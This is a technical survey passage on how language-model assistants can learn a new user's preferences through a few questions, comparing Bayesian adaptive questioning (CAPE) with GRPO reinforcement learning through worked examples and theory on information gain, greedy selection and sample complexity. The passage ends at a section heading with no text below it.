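# Learning a user's preferences in few questions: Bayesian methods and reinforcement learning for aligning language models

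## The problem of learning a new user's preferences in a few questions

Personalizing a language model means fitting its answers to the user as well as to the task. Many methods use a record of the user, such as past conversations or ratings. Without one, the system can ask the user a few questions before it answers, but it must decide which questions to ask and what to infer from the replies. The two main approaches are Bayesian inference, which uses a probability model of people's preferences, and reinforcement learning, which trains the system by scoring its attempts.

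Suppose a physical therapist and a patient with no medical background both ask an AI assistant, "What is the best way to treat lower back pain?" The therapist wants anatomical detail and evidence-based treatment protocols, while the patient wants simple steps in plain language. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and points out that the best answer for one hinders the other. The assistant can't tell from the question who sent it, and neither user is likely to explain unprompted.

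### Cold start, criteria and profiles

A system faces a *cold start* when it has no history of the user, or none relevant to the current task. The term is common in work on recommender systems, which suggest films or products, and there it can also refer to new items. *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, by Schein, Popescul and Pennock, uses it for items that nobody has rated yet. With language models, the missing history is the user's, and even a long-time user may have none that is relevant. For example, someone who has asked for help with code for a year has given few clues about how to explain a diagnosis to them. Bose and colleagues therefore treat every new task as a cold start.

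A *criterion* is a quality of an answer on which users' preferences may differ, such as its formality, its depth or the amount of reassurance in it. A *preference profile* lists the criteria a user cares about for a given task and the level wanted on each. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) also gives each criterion a weight, and the weights sum to one. The therapist's profile for the back pain question might then list technical vocabulary (weight 0.5), cited evidence (0.3) and anatomical detail (0.2), all at a high level. The same person can have different profiles on different days. *PrefDisco* describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who wants precise medical terms while studying for an exam and plain words when she faces an emergency herself.

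The *question budget*, T, is the number of questions the system may ask before it must answer. Bose and colleagues set it at five. In their test data, a task has 20 to 30 criteria, and a user cares about two to four of them on average. If three criteria out of 25 matter, five questions picked at random cover 0.6 of them on average, and in about half of all conversations they cover none. These counts describe simulated users, though, and to make the test harder, Bose and colleagues removed the criteria that recur across many tasks, so real users may have more in common than the simulated ones.

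Users could state their preferences themselves, but most do not. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 multi-turn conversations with its Claude models during one week of January 2026. Users stated a preference about tone or style in 22.7% of them and described the audience for the output in 17.6%. These shares do not measure unmet needs, because a user who states no preference may have none or may like the default style. But the sample probably leaned towards early adopters already comfortable with AI, and even they usually left this information out. Language models do not reliably make up for this by asking questions. The 21 models that Li and colleagues tested asked 1.42 questions on average when they could have asked five.

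### Asking as a decision process

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gave the problem the mathematical form it still has, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, a decision maker acts step by step, seeing only evidence about the true state. Boutilier had in mind software that makes or recommends decisions for a user, on a shopping site or in a clinic. Bose and colleagues adapted the formulation to language models.

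| Element | Decision software (2002) | Language model (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The user's utility function: a value from 0 to 1 for each possible outcome | The user's preference profile for the task |
| Actions | Ask a question, or stop and decide | Pick a criterion not yet asked about |
| Observations | A yes or a no, which may be mistaken | The level the user wants on that criterion, or indifference |
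| Horizon | Open-ended, with a cost for each question | A fixed budget of T questions |
| Final reward | Expected utility of the decision for this user | Match between the answer and the profile |

After t questions the system has a history H_t = {(a_1, v_1), …, (a_t, v_t)}, where a_i is the criterion in question i and v_i is the user's reply. A *policy* π(a | H_t) gives the probability of asking about criterion a next. The goal is to find the policy that leads to final answers that best match users' profiles, averaged over the users and tasks the system may encounter.

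The two versions treat the user's effort differently. When each question carries a penalty, the system should stop as soon as further questioning is worth less than the penalty it adds, so users whose preferences are easy to learn answer fewer questions. With a fixed budget, every user answers T questions, however easy their preferences are to learn, which makes methods easier to compare.

Boutilier used a POMDP mainly because choosing questions one at a time can fail. A *myopic* system values each question by what its answer alone would change, ignoring what later questions could add. Suppose a plain answer is worth 0.6 to everyone, while a technical answer is worth 1 to users who have both clinical training and time to read, and 0 to everyone else. Half of users have the training, half have the time, and the two are independent. With no questions asked, the technical answer is worth 0.25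 on average. A yes to either question raises that to 0.5, which is still below 0.6. Since neither question alone can change which answer the system gives, a myopic system asks neither. But asking both produces an average gain of 0.1, because a quarter of users say yes twice and gain 0.4 each from the technical answer.

Both versions also assume that the hidden state exists and is fixed before any question is asked. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) dispute this in *Beyond expert users*. They asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, and all of them requested examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. The right action for such a user may be to show two sample answers, which the list of actions above does not include. Bose and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help users form preferences they have not yet considered.

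### Why pooled preferences are not enough

Developers already train language models on human preferences, chiefly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model that predicts their choices, then train the language model to give answers with high predicted reward. The reward model takes the question and the answer as input, but not the identity of the judge. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that a reward model fitted this way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. In the paper's hypothetical example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes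 the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts poorer students a great deal. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) showed that RLHF in effect optimizes for a "mythical" representative user, and that even average satisfaction can then fall far below what was achievable. Some other ways of pooling preferences lose less, but they all produce a single ranking of answers to the back pain question, so the ranking is the same for the therapist and the patient, who send identical text.

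A model trained on pooled preferences can still follow a user's profile once it has one. The remaining problem is obtaining the profile, which the two approaches do differently.

The Bayesian approach first learns which preferences go together from the complete profiles of many earlier people. For instance, users who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too. For a new user, the system keeps a probability estimate of the whole profile and asks the question it expects to be most informative. After each reply, it revises the estimate, even for criteria it never asks about. CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), developed by Bose and colleagues, works this way.

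Reinforcement learning trains a language model to ask the questions. The model practices in many conversations with simulated users. Each conversation gets a score for how well the final answer suited the user, and training makes the questions from high-scoring conversations more likely. Bose and colleagues trained their alternative to CAPE with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which scores each attempt against others on the same prompt.

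### From experimental design to recommender systems

The Bayesian approach goes back to the statistics of experiments. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, represented the experimenter's prior knowledge as a probability distribution and used Claude Shannon's information theory to measure how much an experiment can be expected to add to it. For a question to a user, this measure is the *expected information gain*, which is how much the question should reduce uncertainty about the user, averaged over the possible answers. Lindley meant it for experiments that aim at knowledge rather than a decision. An assistant must decide what to write, and some of what it could learn about a user doesn't affect that decision.

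*Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) studied how MovieLens, a film recommendation site, should question new users. The paper noted that a question reveals little if most people would give the same answer, such as whether they like vanilla ice cream, or if most people can't answer it, such as what they thought of Burkina Faso. Asking about the films with the highest *entropy*, meaning those on which opinion was most evenly spread, proved unusable in a pilot, where two people each had to look through several hundred films to find ten they could rate. Rashid and colleagues therefore also tested rules that combined entropy with popularity, the chance that a new user had seen the film. Sparse profiles also make many questions unanswerable, since a user who cares about three criteria out of 25 has nothing to say about the other 22.

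*Collaborative filtering* predicts one person's ratings from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin (2012), in *Active Collaborative Filtering*, a paper that dates from 2003, used such predictions to choose what to ask. Let V be the predicted rating of the best item the system could recommend now. For a candidate question q, the system works out what V would become after each possible reply r, and computes

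EVOI(q) = Σ_r P(r) · V(after r) − V(now),

the expected value of information. A question scores well only if some reply would lead to a better recommendation. On ratings of 1,003 films by 5,831 users, these questions improved recommendations more than random ones did, especially for users who had rated few films. High-entropy questions did no better than random ones. A likely reason is that a film can divide audiences without the division predicting anything about other films. Expected information gain avoids that fault when it measures what a reply reveals about the whole profile, but it still gives credit for information that would never change the answer.

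Another difficulty is that after only a few replies, the system's best estimate of a user may be badly wrong. Jin and Si (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach toward Active Learning for Collaborative Filtering*, found that questions chosen as though this estimate were right could do worse than questions chosen at random. They instead averaged over all the user types still compatible with the replies, weighting each by its probability. A language model that can ask only five questions faces this problem for the whole conversation.

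These systems asked for ratings of known items. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) replaced the ratings with ordinary conversation, in which a language model words the questions and a probability model of the user's tastes guides their topics. The system still recommends items from a list. An assistant that writes its own answer has no such list. The relevant criteria also change from task to task, and one piece of text has to satisfy the user's whole profile at once.

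### Preferences and missing facts

An assistant answering the back pain question might also ask how long the pain has lasted or whether a leg has gone numb. The answers to these factual questions can change which treatment is right, while a question about vocabulary or length affects only how best to explain it. Missing facts are often noticeable from the request itself, as when someone asks for a drug dose without giving the patient's weight. But a request can include every relevant fact and still reveal nothing about the person who will read the answer.

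Other research deals with missing facts. MediQ tests whether models can identify what information about a patient is missing, and QuestBench tests whether they can find the question that resolves an ambiguous task. Bose and colleagues avoid such cases by using tasks that need no clarification, so any benefit from a question comes from learning about the user.

Real requests can leave out both details of the task and the user's preferences. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) uses two weeks of logs from three junior researchers who worked with an AI research agent, and compares their first queries with the versions they wrote after seeing an answer. The first queries left out details of scope, terminology and preferences. A sample of three people is too small to show how common each kind of omission is. Still, an assistant that has to ask about scope has fewer questions left for preferences,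 so a method that needs five questions to learn preferences may not get to ask them all when the task is vague.

### Structure and size

The part of CAPE that models the user has only about 12,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. CAPE's answers still matched users' preferences better than those of the eight-billion-parameter language model that Bose and colleagues trained with GRPO. They conclude that success depends on exploiting *factored structure*, meaning that a profile splits into separate, labelled criteria whose values are correlated across users, and that model capacity "matters little". *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) provides some support from a related problem, predicting individual users' preferences with reward models. In all three of its domains, a seven-billion-parameter model beat a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family, InternLM2.

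However, the comparison between CAPE and GRPO does not isolate the effect of model size. CAPE learns from a separate label for every criterion, while GRPO learns from only one score per conversation, so the richer labels could account for much of the gap. Both also pass their predicted profile to the same large model, GPT-4.1, which writes the answer, so the 12,000-parameter model replaces only the model that asks the questions. To separate the effects of structure and size, researchers would have to vary the size of the questioning model while keeping the form of its training data fixed, then vary the form of the data while keeping the size fixed.

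## How a Bayesian method chooses questions and fills in unasked preferences

CAPE works in two stages, one before a new user arrives and one during the conversation. Its learned parameters don't change in the second stage, so Bose and colleagues call that stage training-free.

### From complete profiles to a finished answer

The first stage needs a set of complete profiles, each paired with its task x. From these, CAPE learns a starting belief for each criterion, b_0(v | c) = P(v | c, x), the probability that a user with this task wants level v on criterion c. These starting beliefs describe the average user. To infer a particular user's other preferences from their replies, CAPE also needs information about how the criteria are connected.

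It connects them through a hidden variable z, which summarizes what kind of user this is. The central assumption is

P(m | z, x) = ∏_c P(v_c | c, z, x),

where m is the profile and v_c is the level wanted on criterion c. In words, if the system knew z, learning one preference would not help it predict another. Any link between wanting detail and wanting worked examples has to run through z.

This assumption keeps the model small. With 15 criteria, each with five levels and the option of indifference, there are 6^15 possible profiles, or about 470 billion, and an unrestricted model would need a probability for each. If z is one of ten user types, the product needs only 750 probabilities, plus nine for how common the types are. However, the model cannot represent correlations between preferences within a type. If the clinicians who want citations also tend to want short answers, the model can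 represent that only if they have their own type.

When the user gives reply v_t to a question about criterion a_t, CAPE updates its belief about z with Bayes' rule:

P(z | H_t, x) ∝ P(v_t | a_t, z, x) · P(z | H_{t−1}, x).

Each value of z keeps its previous probability, multiplied by how likely a user of that kind was to give this reply. Rescaling then makes the probabilities sum to one. For a criterion the system has not asked about, the new belief is an average over the possible kinds of user:

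b_t(v | c) = Σ_z P(v | c, z, x) · P(z | H_t, x).

Since every criterion depends on z, a single reply can shift the predictions for all of them. The whole conversation runs as follows:

1. Start from P(z | x) and an empty history.
2. Score every criterion not yet asked about, and select one.
3. Ask which level the user wants, from 1 to 5. The user may also have no strong preference.
4. Update the belief about z.
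5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the question budget T runs out.
6. Predict a level for every criterion, and give the task and the predicted profile to the solver, the language model that writes the answer.

The belief model considers only the 15 criteria most relevant to the task, which narrows the options before the first question. If those 15 include all three criteria that matter to a user, five random questions cover one of the three on average, compared with 0.6 when choosing from 25 criteria. The belief model also cannot predict a preference on a criterion that was absent from its training profiles.

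The solver can be any language model, because CAPE does not train it. Its prompt describes the preferences as information "gathered from a conversation with the user" and instructs it to use only those preferences and neutral defaults for everything else. The prompt does not mark which preferences are guesses or how confident CAPE is in them, so the solver can give an inferred preference as much weight as a stated one. Bose and colleagues recommend that deployed systems disclose when they rely on inference and let users correct the inferred preferences.

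### Two models of the user

Bose and colleagues tried two belief models. The easier one to understand is a mixture of user types, in which z is a number from 1 to K. Each type has its own probabilities for the levels on each criterion, and the two formulas above apply as written.

The other is Bayesian linear regression, which predicts the level on each criterion from the user's replies on the others:

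v_c = β_c · z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²).

Here z is a list of 28 features, two for each of the other 14 criteria. The first is 1 if the user has answered for that criterion and 0 if not. The second is the level the user gave on a normalized scale, or 0 if there is no answer yet. With an intercept, each criterion has 29 weights, so the about 400 criteria across the four areas of the test data have roughly 12,000 weights in total. If the regression for worked examples has a positive weight on the level of detail, a user who asks for a lot of detail gets a higher predicted level for worked examples.

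The two models use Bayes' rule at different times. The mixture uses it during the conversation to infer z, which is hidden. In the regression, z is a record of what the user has said, and the uncertainty is in the weights β_c, which the first stage learns as a normal distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. During the conversation, the system only fills in features and computes the prediction, a normal distribution with mean μ_c · z and variance zᵀΣ_c z + σ². The regression outperformed the mixture on all four sets of test tasks, so Bose and colleagues used it for their main results.

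### Choosing the next question

Any rule that scores the remaining criteria can pick the next question. The simplest rule picks one at random. The belief model still learns from the replies, so random selection shows how much of the benefit comes from inference alone.

*Uncertainty sampling* picks the criterion whose answer is hardest to predict. It measures this by entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is 1 bit for a yes-or-no question with even odds and 0 when the answer is certain. Expected information gain instead measures how much the reply should reduce uncertainty about z:

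I(v_c; z | H_t, x) = H[z | H_t, x] − E_v H[z | H_t, (c, v), x].

The last term is the entropy remaining after the reply, averaged over the possible replies v. Both rules also have a softmax variant, which picks each criterion with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). As τ increases, the selection shifts from almost always the top-scoring criterion to nearly uniform across criteria.

Suppose the users who ask about back pain come in two equally common types, roughly clinicians (type 1) and lay patients (type 2), and all questions have yes-or-no answers. Question A is whether the user wants technical terms, and 90% of type 1 and 20% of type 2 say yes. Question B is whether the user wants bullet points, and 60% of type 1 and 50% of type 2 say yes. Overall, 55% of users say yes to each question, so both answers have an entropy of 0.993 bits and uncertainty sampling ranks the two questions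 equally.

Their information gains are very different. At the start, the uncertainty about the user's type is 1 bit. A yes to A raises the probability of type 1 from 0.5 to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, which leaves 0.68 bits. A no lowers it to 0.05/0.45 = 0.11, which leaves 0.50 bits. The expected gain is therefore

1 − (0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50) ≈ 0.40 bits.

The same calculation for B gives 0.007 bits, because both types answer it in nearly the same way.

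The reply to A also changes the prediction for criterion C, whether the user wants cited evidence, even though the system hasn't asked about it. Among type 1 users, 80% want cited evidence, compared with 10% of type 2 users. Before any question, the probability that this user wants it is 0.45. It rises to 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.67 after a yes to A and falls to 0.18 after a no. But if the system writes "wants cited evidence" into the profile of everyone who said yes to A, it will be wrong for about a third of them.

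Adding two more criteria shows how a reply can change the next question. The table gives each question's expected gain in bits at the start and after each possible reply to A.

| Criterion | Yes, type 1 | Yes, type 2 | At the start | After yes to A | After no to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: technical terms | 90% | 20% | 0.40 | – | – |
| B: bullet points | 60% | 50% | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
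| C: cited evidence | 80% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| D: anatomical detail | 50% | 0% | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| E: reasons for each step | 100% | 50% | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

A and C tie as the best first question, and in this example the system picks A. If the user says yes, they are probably type 1, so the system asks about E next. Every type 1 user says yes to E, so a no would rule out type 1. If the user says no to A, the system asks about D, because only type 1 users say yes to D. With only two questions allowed, the system never asks about C and has to infer the user's answer.

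Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, gave a formula that explains why A is a better question than B. When answers are independent given the hidden variable z, the gain from a question equals the entropy of its answer minus the entropy that would remain if z were known. The gain is 0.993 − 0.595 = 0.398 for A and 0.993 − 0.985 = 0.008 for B. Nearly all the uncertainty about B is variation between people of the same type. Krause and Guestrin applied their method to choosing where to measure temperature in a building. Picking the most uncertain locations tends to put sensors along the edges, where part of their range falls outside the area of interest.

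When answers are noisy, uncertainty sampling can do worse than asking questions at random. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) simulated people choosing between pairs of gambles and tried to work out which of four economic theories each person followed. The people sometimes chose the gamble that their theory rated lower. Uncertainty sampling identified the right theory significantly less often than random questions did, while information gain identified it more often. A likely reason is that when all four theories rate two gambles about equally, the person's choice is very hard to predict and reveals almost nothing, like the answer to B.

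### Why an ordinary Gaussian model asks everyone the same questions

In the example, different replies led to different second questions. This does not happen in every Bayesian model. A common choice for numerical preferences is a joint Gaussian distribution, in which all the levels follow one multivariate normal distribution. Take two criteria, each with variance 1, and a correlation of ρ between them. After the user gives level v_1 on the first, the prediction for the second has

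mean μ_2 + ρ(v_1 − μ_1) and variance 1 − ρ².

The reply v_1 affects the mean but not the variance. With ρ = 0.6, the variance is 0.64 whatever the user said. The same holds for any number of criteria. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) notes this for temperature sensors, where the remaining uncertainty depends on which sensors the system reads but not on the readings.

For a normal distribution, entropy depends only on the variance. Uncertainty sampling and information gain therefore produce a fixed list of questions, which the system could compute before any user answers. In Golovin and Krause's sensor experiment, the order could vary only because some sensors failed to report. A user with no opinion on a criterion could have a similar effect if the system treats that reply as a missing value.

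A fixed list of questions is not a fault in such a model, because adapting the questions cannot reduce the variance further if no reply can change how much each remaining question would reduce it. The answers still differ between users because the predicted means do. How often a system changes its next question after a reply is therefore a poor measure of quality on its own.

CAPE's regression avoids the fixed order because the user's replies are part of z, and z appears in the variance zᵀΣ_c z + σ². Suppose the errors in the weights are independent, and the weight on one reply has variance s. A reply with normalized level v then adds s·v² to the variance, so a level of 1 adds 25 times as much as a level of 0.2. Two users who answer the same question differently can therefore get different rankings of the remaining criteria.

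However, this variance is not a straightforward measure of how much the system still has to learn about the user. For the regression, Bose and colleagues score a question c by how much it should reduce the variance of the other predictions:

I(c | H_t) = Σ_{c′≠c} ( Var[v_c′ | H_t] − E_v Var[v_c′ | H_t, (c, v)] ).

They also call this information gain, but it differs from the entropy formula, which would not work here because z is not hidden. The regression does not guarantee that the variance falls as replies come in. The noise term σ² stays the same, and if the errors in the weights are independent, each reply increases zᵀΣ_c z, since an unanswered criterion contributes zero and an answered one contributes a positive amount. Correlated errors can reverse this, and the variance is then smallest for users whose replies resemble those in the training data. The score therefore partly measures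 how well the training data cover similar users.

This may help explain why the choice of rule mattered little. Bose and colleagues used validation data to choose a rule for each set of tasks, and information gain performed best on only one of the four sets. The rules, including random selection, differed by at most 0.04 points on a five-point scale.

### Choosing greedily or planning ahead

Information gain and uncertainty sampling are both myopic, or *greedy*, because neither plans ahead. But a system using information gain would still ask both questions in the earlier example of clinical training and time to read, because each resolves a full bit of uncertainty about the user, even though neither reply alone would change the system's answer.

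Finding the best plan is hard in general. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) distinguishes a fixed set of observations from a conditional plan, in which each choice depends on earlier results. It gives efficient optimal algorithms for both when the variables form a chain, such as one sensor's readings over time. For somewhat more general structures, finding the best set of observations is believed to be much harder than the usual hard problems in computer science. In naive Bayes models, such as CAPE's mixture of user types, all observations are independent given one hidden variable. Even for these models, there is no known fast way to compute how much a given set of observations would improve decisions.

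These results describe how computation grows with the size of the problem, and CAPE's problem is small. With 15 criteria, six possible replies and five questions, there are about 25 million histories if the order of the questions is ignored. A computer can check them all to find the plan that leaves the least expected uncertainty about the user's type. An assistant with hundreds of criteria or a longer conversation would need a shortcut.

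Diminishing returns justify greedy selection in theory. In the worked example, question C is worth 0.40 bits if asked first, but only 0.21 bits on average after A, because the two answers reveal much the same thing. A measure is called *submodular* if adding an item to a set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in that one. In their 2012 paper, Krause and Guestrin proved that information gain about a hidden variable is submodular if the answers are independent given that variable, as CAPE's factorization assumes. Greedy selection of L questions then captures at least 1 − (1 − 1/L)^L of the information in the best fixed set of L. This lower bound is 67% for five questions and approaches 1 − 1/e, about 63%, for long lists.

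Without the independence assumption, this guarantee can fail. Suppose a user wants diagrams if exactly one of two other preferences is present, and each of those is present in half of users, independently. Asking about just one of them leaves the chance of wanting diagrams at 50%, while asking about both determines whether the user wants diagrams. A greedy system that scores each question only by how much its answer would help predict the diagram preference would give both questions a score of zero.

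The guarantee also compares greedy selection with a list fixed in advance, but a system that asks one question at a time can react to the replies. Golovin and Krause extended the idea to this case. A measure is *adaptive submodular* if the expected benefit of a question never rises as replies come in. If the expected benefit is also never negative, greedy selection achieves at least 63% of what the best adaptive plan achieves with the same number of questions. Ten greedy questions achieve at least 86% of what the best five-question plan does. The guarantee weakens if the probability model is wrong, which matters for a system whose model comes from simulated users. If errors in the estimated benefits mean that the chosen question may have only half the benefit of the best one, the guarantee drops from 63% to 39%.

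Information gain does not always meet the stricter condition, even under CAPE's factorization. If 90% of users in the worked example were type 1, question C would have an information gain of 0.14 bits at the start. An unexpected no to question A would lower the probability of type 1 to 0.53 and raise C's information gain to 0.39 bits, because the system would be less sure of the user's type. Golovin and Krause's theorem therefore does not cover this case.

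Their main result about questioning avoids the difficulty by assuming replies without noise, so that each reply rules out some hypotheses. But people of the same type do not all want the same things, and repeating a question does not remove this variation, because the user would give the same reply again. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) addresses this persistent noise. It proves that greedy information gain is still close to optimal if the answers stay distinct enough despite the noise. It also gives examples where the answers are not distinct enough and greedy selection fails to find informative questions. The case for greedy selection in CAPE is therefore stronger when user types differ clearly in their answers than when their answers overlap as much as they do on question B.

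A greedy system can also waste questions on information that doesn't affect its answer. Suppose there are 100 equally common user types, and the same answer suits all of them except type 100. The system can ask "Are you type 1?", "Are you type 2?" and so on. Only the question about type 100 matters, but all 100 questions reveal the same amount about the user's type, so a greedy system may ask about 50 before it knows which answer to give. This example is adapted from Golovin and colleagues, who also showed that measuring information about the right answer, instead of the type, does not solve the problem in general. Some questions are useful only in combination, and a greedy rule can then need far more questions than the best plan.

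Their alternative links every two hypotheses that call for different decisions, weights each link by the hypotheses' probabilities, and picks the question expected to cut the most total weight. In the example, it starts with type 100. The number of questions it needs is provably within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. Applying this to a language model would require deciding when two profiles call for the same answer, which is harder for free text than for a choice between treatments.

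Bose and colleagues argue that planning would add little to CAPE, for two reasons. First, the belief model uses each reply to update its estimates for all the other criteria, so a greedy choice already captures much of the reply's later value. This is true of what a reply reveals directly, but planning would also account for which follow-up questions the reply would make worthwhile. Second, all their selection rules scored about the same. But none of those rules looks more than one question ahead, so the comparison cannot show what planning would achieve. It does suggest that, on these tasks, inferring the unasked preferences matters more than choosing among reasonable questions.

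They leave the direct comparison to future work and suggest two ways to make it, both keeping the belief model fixed. One is to search through possible future questions and replies before choosing each question. The other is to train a questioning policy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it after every question for the information that question produced. They expect planning to help more when fewer questions can be asked, when a few criteria matter much more than the rest, or when the belief model is weaker.

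## Why reinforcement learning from one final score needs more data

Bose and colleagues used GRPO to train the language model Llama 3.1 8B as the questioning policy. Its prompt lists and describes the criteria it can ask about, but doesn't include which preferences tend to go together, so the policy has to learn this from the scores of its own practice conversations.

### Training on whole conversations

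Each practice conversation follows the same steps:

1. The training program picks a task and a simulated user, which is a language model playing a person with a hidden profile.
2. The policy asks T questions, and the simulated user replies.
3. The policy writes out the profile it has inferred, and the solver uses that profile to answer the task.
4. A judge, also a language model, gives the answer a PrefAlign score, which measures how well it matches the level the user wanted on each criterion, weighted by importance.
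5. GRPO adjusts the policy according to the score.

The score in step 4 is a *terminal reward*, a single score given at the end rather than after each question. The algorithm therefore has to solve a *credit assignment* problem, which means working out which earlier decisions produced the final score. A reply of "I don't have a strong preference" suggests that the question was wasted, but the algorithm receives no separate score for that question.

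A score of 3.5 is also hard to interpret without knowing what other questions would have achieved for the same task. An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second model to predict the expected score, and this model is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, replaced the second model with the average score of several attempts at the same prompt. If G attempts have scores r_1, …, r_G, the *advantage* of attempt i is

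A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r).

Suppose a simulated patient with back pain cares only about plain vocabulary and reassurance. The policy has four practice conversations with this patient and asks three questions in each. The scores have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71.

| Conversation | Criteria asked about | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vocabulary, reassurance, humor | 4.5 | +1.41 |
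| 2 | Vocabulary, humor, citations | 3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Reassurance, humor, storytelling | 3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Humor, citations, storytelling | 2.5 | −1.41 |

GRPO gives every token (a word or part of a word) in an attempt the same advantage, so in conversation 1 the useless question about humor gets as much credit as the two useful ones. Averaging over the four conversations partly corrects this. The questions about vocabulary and reassurance have an average advantage of +0.71, and those about citations and storytelling average −0.71. The humor question was just as useless as those last two, but it averages zero because the policy asked it in every conversation. GRPO needs conversations without the humor question to learn to drop it.

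To update the policy, GRPO maximizes the average over all attempts and tokens of

min(ρ A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β · KL.

Here ρ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1. Bose and colleagues used ε = 0.2, so raising the probability of a token in a successful conversation by more than 20% brings no further gain. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

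GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If all four conversations had scored 3.5, every advantage would be zero. If they had scored 3.51, 3.50, 3.50 and 3.49, the advantages would be the same as in the table, so a trivial difference, perhaps an inconsistency in the judge, would affect the policy as much as a large one. The quality of the estimate depends on the size of the group and the diversity of its scores (*OR Else*, 2026). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this is why GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than related methods. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt, and Bose and colleagues used eight. With eight, the group average has a standard error of 35% of the scores' standard deviation, compared with 13% for 64.

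### The argument for an exponential gap

Bose and colleagues argue that the amount of data needed for reinforcement learning grows exponentially with the question budget T, while the amount needed for CAPE's belief model does not depend on T.

They start by counting. With C = 20 criteria and T = 5 questions, there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 = 1,860,480 ordered sequences of questions, and they say that reinforcement learning must explore "a substantial fraction of this space". Including the replies makes the number far larger. If each question has V possible replies, the number of possible histories grows as (CV)^T. With five levels and indifference, V is 6, and 120^5 is about 25 billion. Excluding repeated questions leaves about 14 billion. The number of training conversations is then at least of the order

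(T²/ε²) · f(C, V, T),

where ε is the permitted error and f is a measure of complexity that grows with the number of histories.

The belief model learns from complete profiles instead. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a mixture of K user types needs at most on the order of K·C·V/ε² profiles, and the regression needs at most on the order of C·d/ε², where d is the number of weights per criterion. Neither bound depends on T. With ten types, 20 criteria and six replies, K·C·V is 1,200. Collecting a profile takes up to 20 questions, the same number as four practice conversations of five questions each. Every reply is a label the model can learn from directly.

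### Where the exponential comes from

The lower bounds that Bose and colleagues cite for reinforcement learning grow polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps, as they state in their appendix. They get an exponential bound by counting every possible history as a separate state.

That would be appropriate for a learner that keeps a table with one entry per history and learns nothing about one entry from another. If two users both asked for technical terms and no bullet points, but gave those replies in opposite orders, such a learner would have to find out separately what to ask each of them next. A language model does not keep such a table, and what it learns from one history can change its behavior in similar ones. Just ignoring the order of the questions reduces the 1,860,480 sequences to 15,504 sets of five questions.

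Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs*, studied a closely related problem. A website has visitors of M hidden types and can show each visitor only H of its A items before they leave. Kwon and colleagues call the table of histories the "naive approach". If each item can produce Z different reactions, this approach needs on the order of (AZ)^H/ε² visits. They proved that a learner that uses the hidden types needs only

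poly(A) + poly(M, H)^min(M, H)

visits, where poly stands for some polynomial. Adding items is therefore much less costly than the table suggests. An exponential remains, but it depends on the number of types or the length of the visit, whichever is smaller. The result does not cover terminal rewards, because the website's learner sees a reward after every item.

*RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) proved a lower bound on the data needed for a more general problem, and this bound is exponential in the number of hidden types. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploring when actions can change the situation. But asking about a preference does not change the user's profile, at least in Bose and colleagues' formulation.

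*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013; originally from 2000) showed that the amount of data required need not depend on the number of histories. The method draws a set of scenarios in advance, each with a starting state and all the random numbers the simulation will need, and tests every candidate policy on the same set. The number of scenarios needed for reliable estimates depends on how varied the candidate policies are, not on how many states the problem has, and grows only polynomially with the length of the task.

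For a questioning policy, a scenario is essentially one simulated user. A standard calculation (Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound) gives the number of users, m, needed to estimate the average score of every policy in a set Π to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, when scores run from 0 to 1:

m = ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.05, and the solver always gives the same answer to the same replies. If the candidates are the 15,504 fixed sets of five questions, about 2,700 users are enough. If they include every plan that can choose a different next question after each reply, the number rises to about 870,000, still far below 14 billion. Most of the increase comes from the 1,296 combinations of replies that can precede the fifth question, so the number of users grows exponentially with T for unrestricted plans. A smaller, structured set of plans would need fewer users.

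The formula counts users, not conversations, and testing every plan on every user would be impossible in practice. It also provides no useful guarantee for an eight-billion-parameter model, which can represent far too many policies. But it shows that exponential growth is avoidable when learning a policy from final scores.

### What a single final score costs

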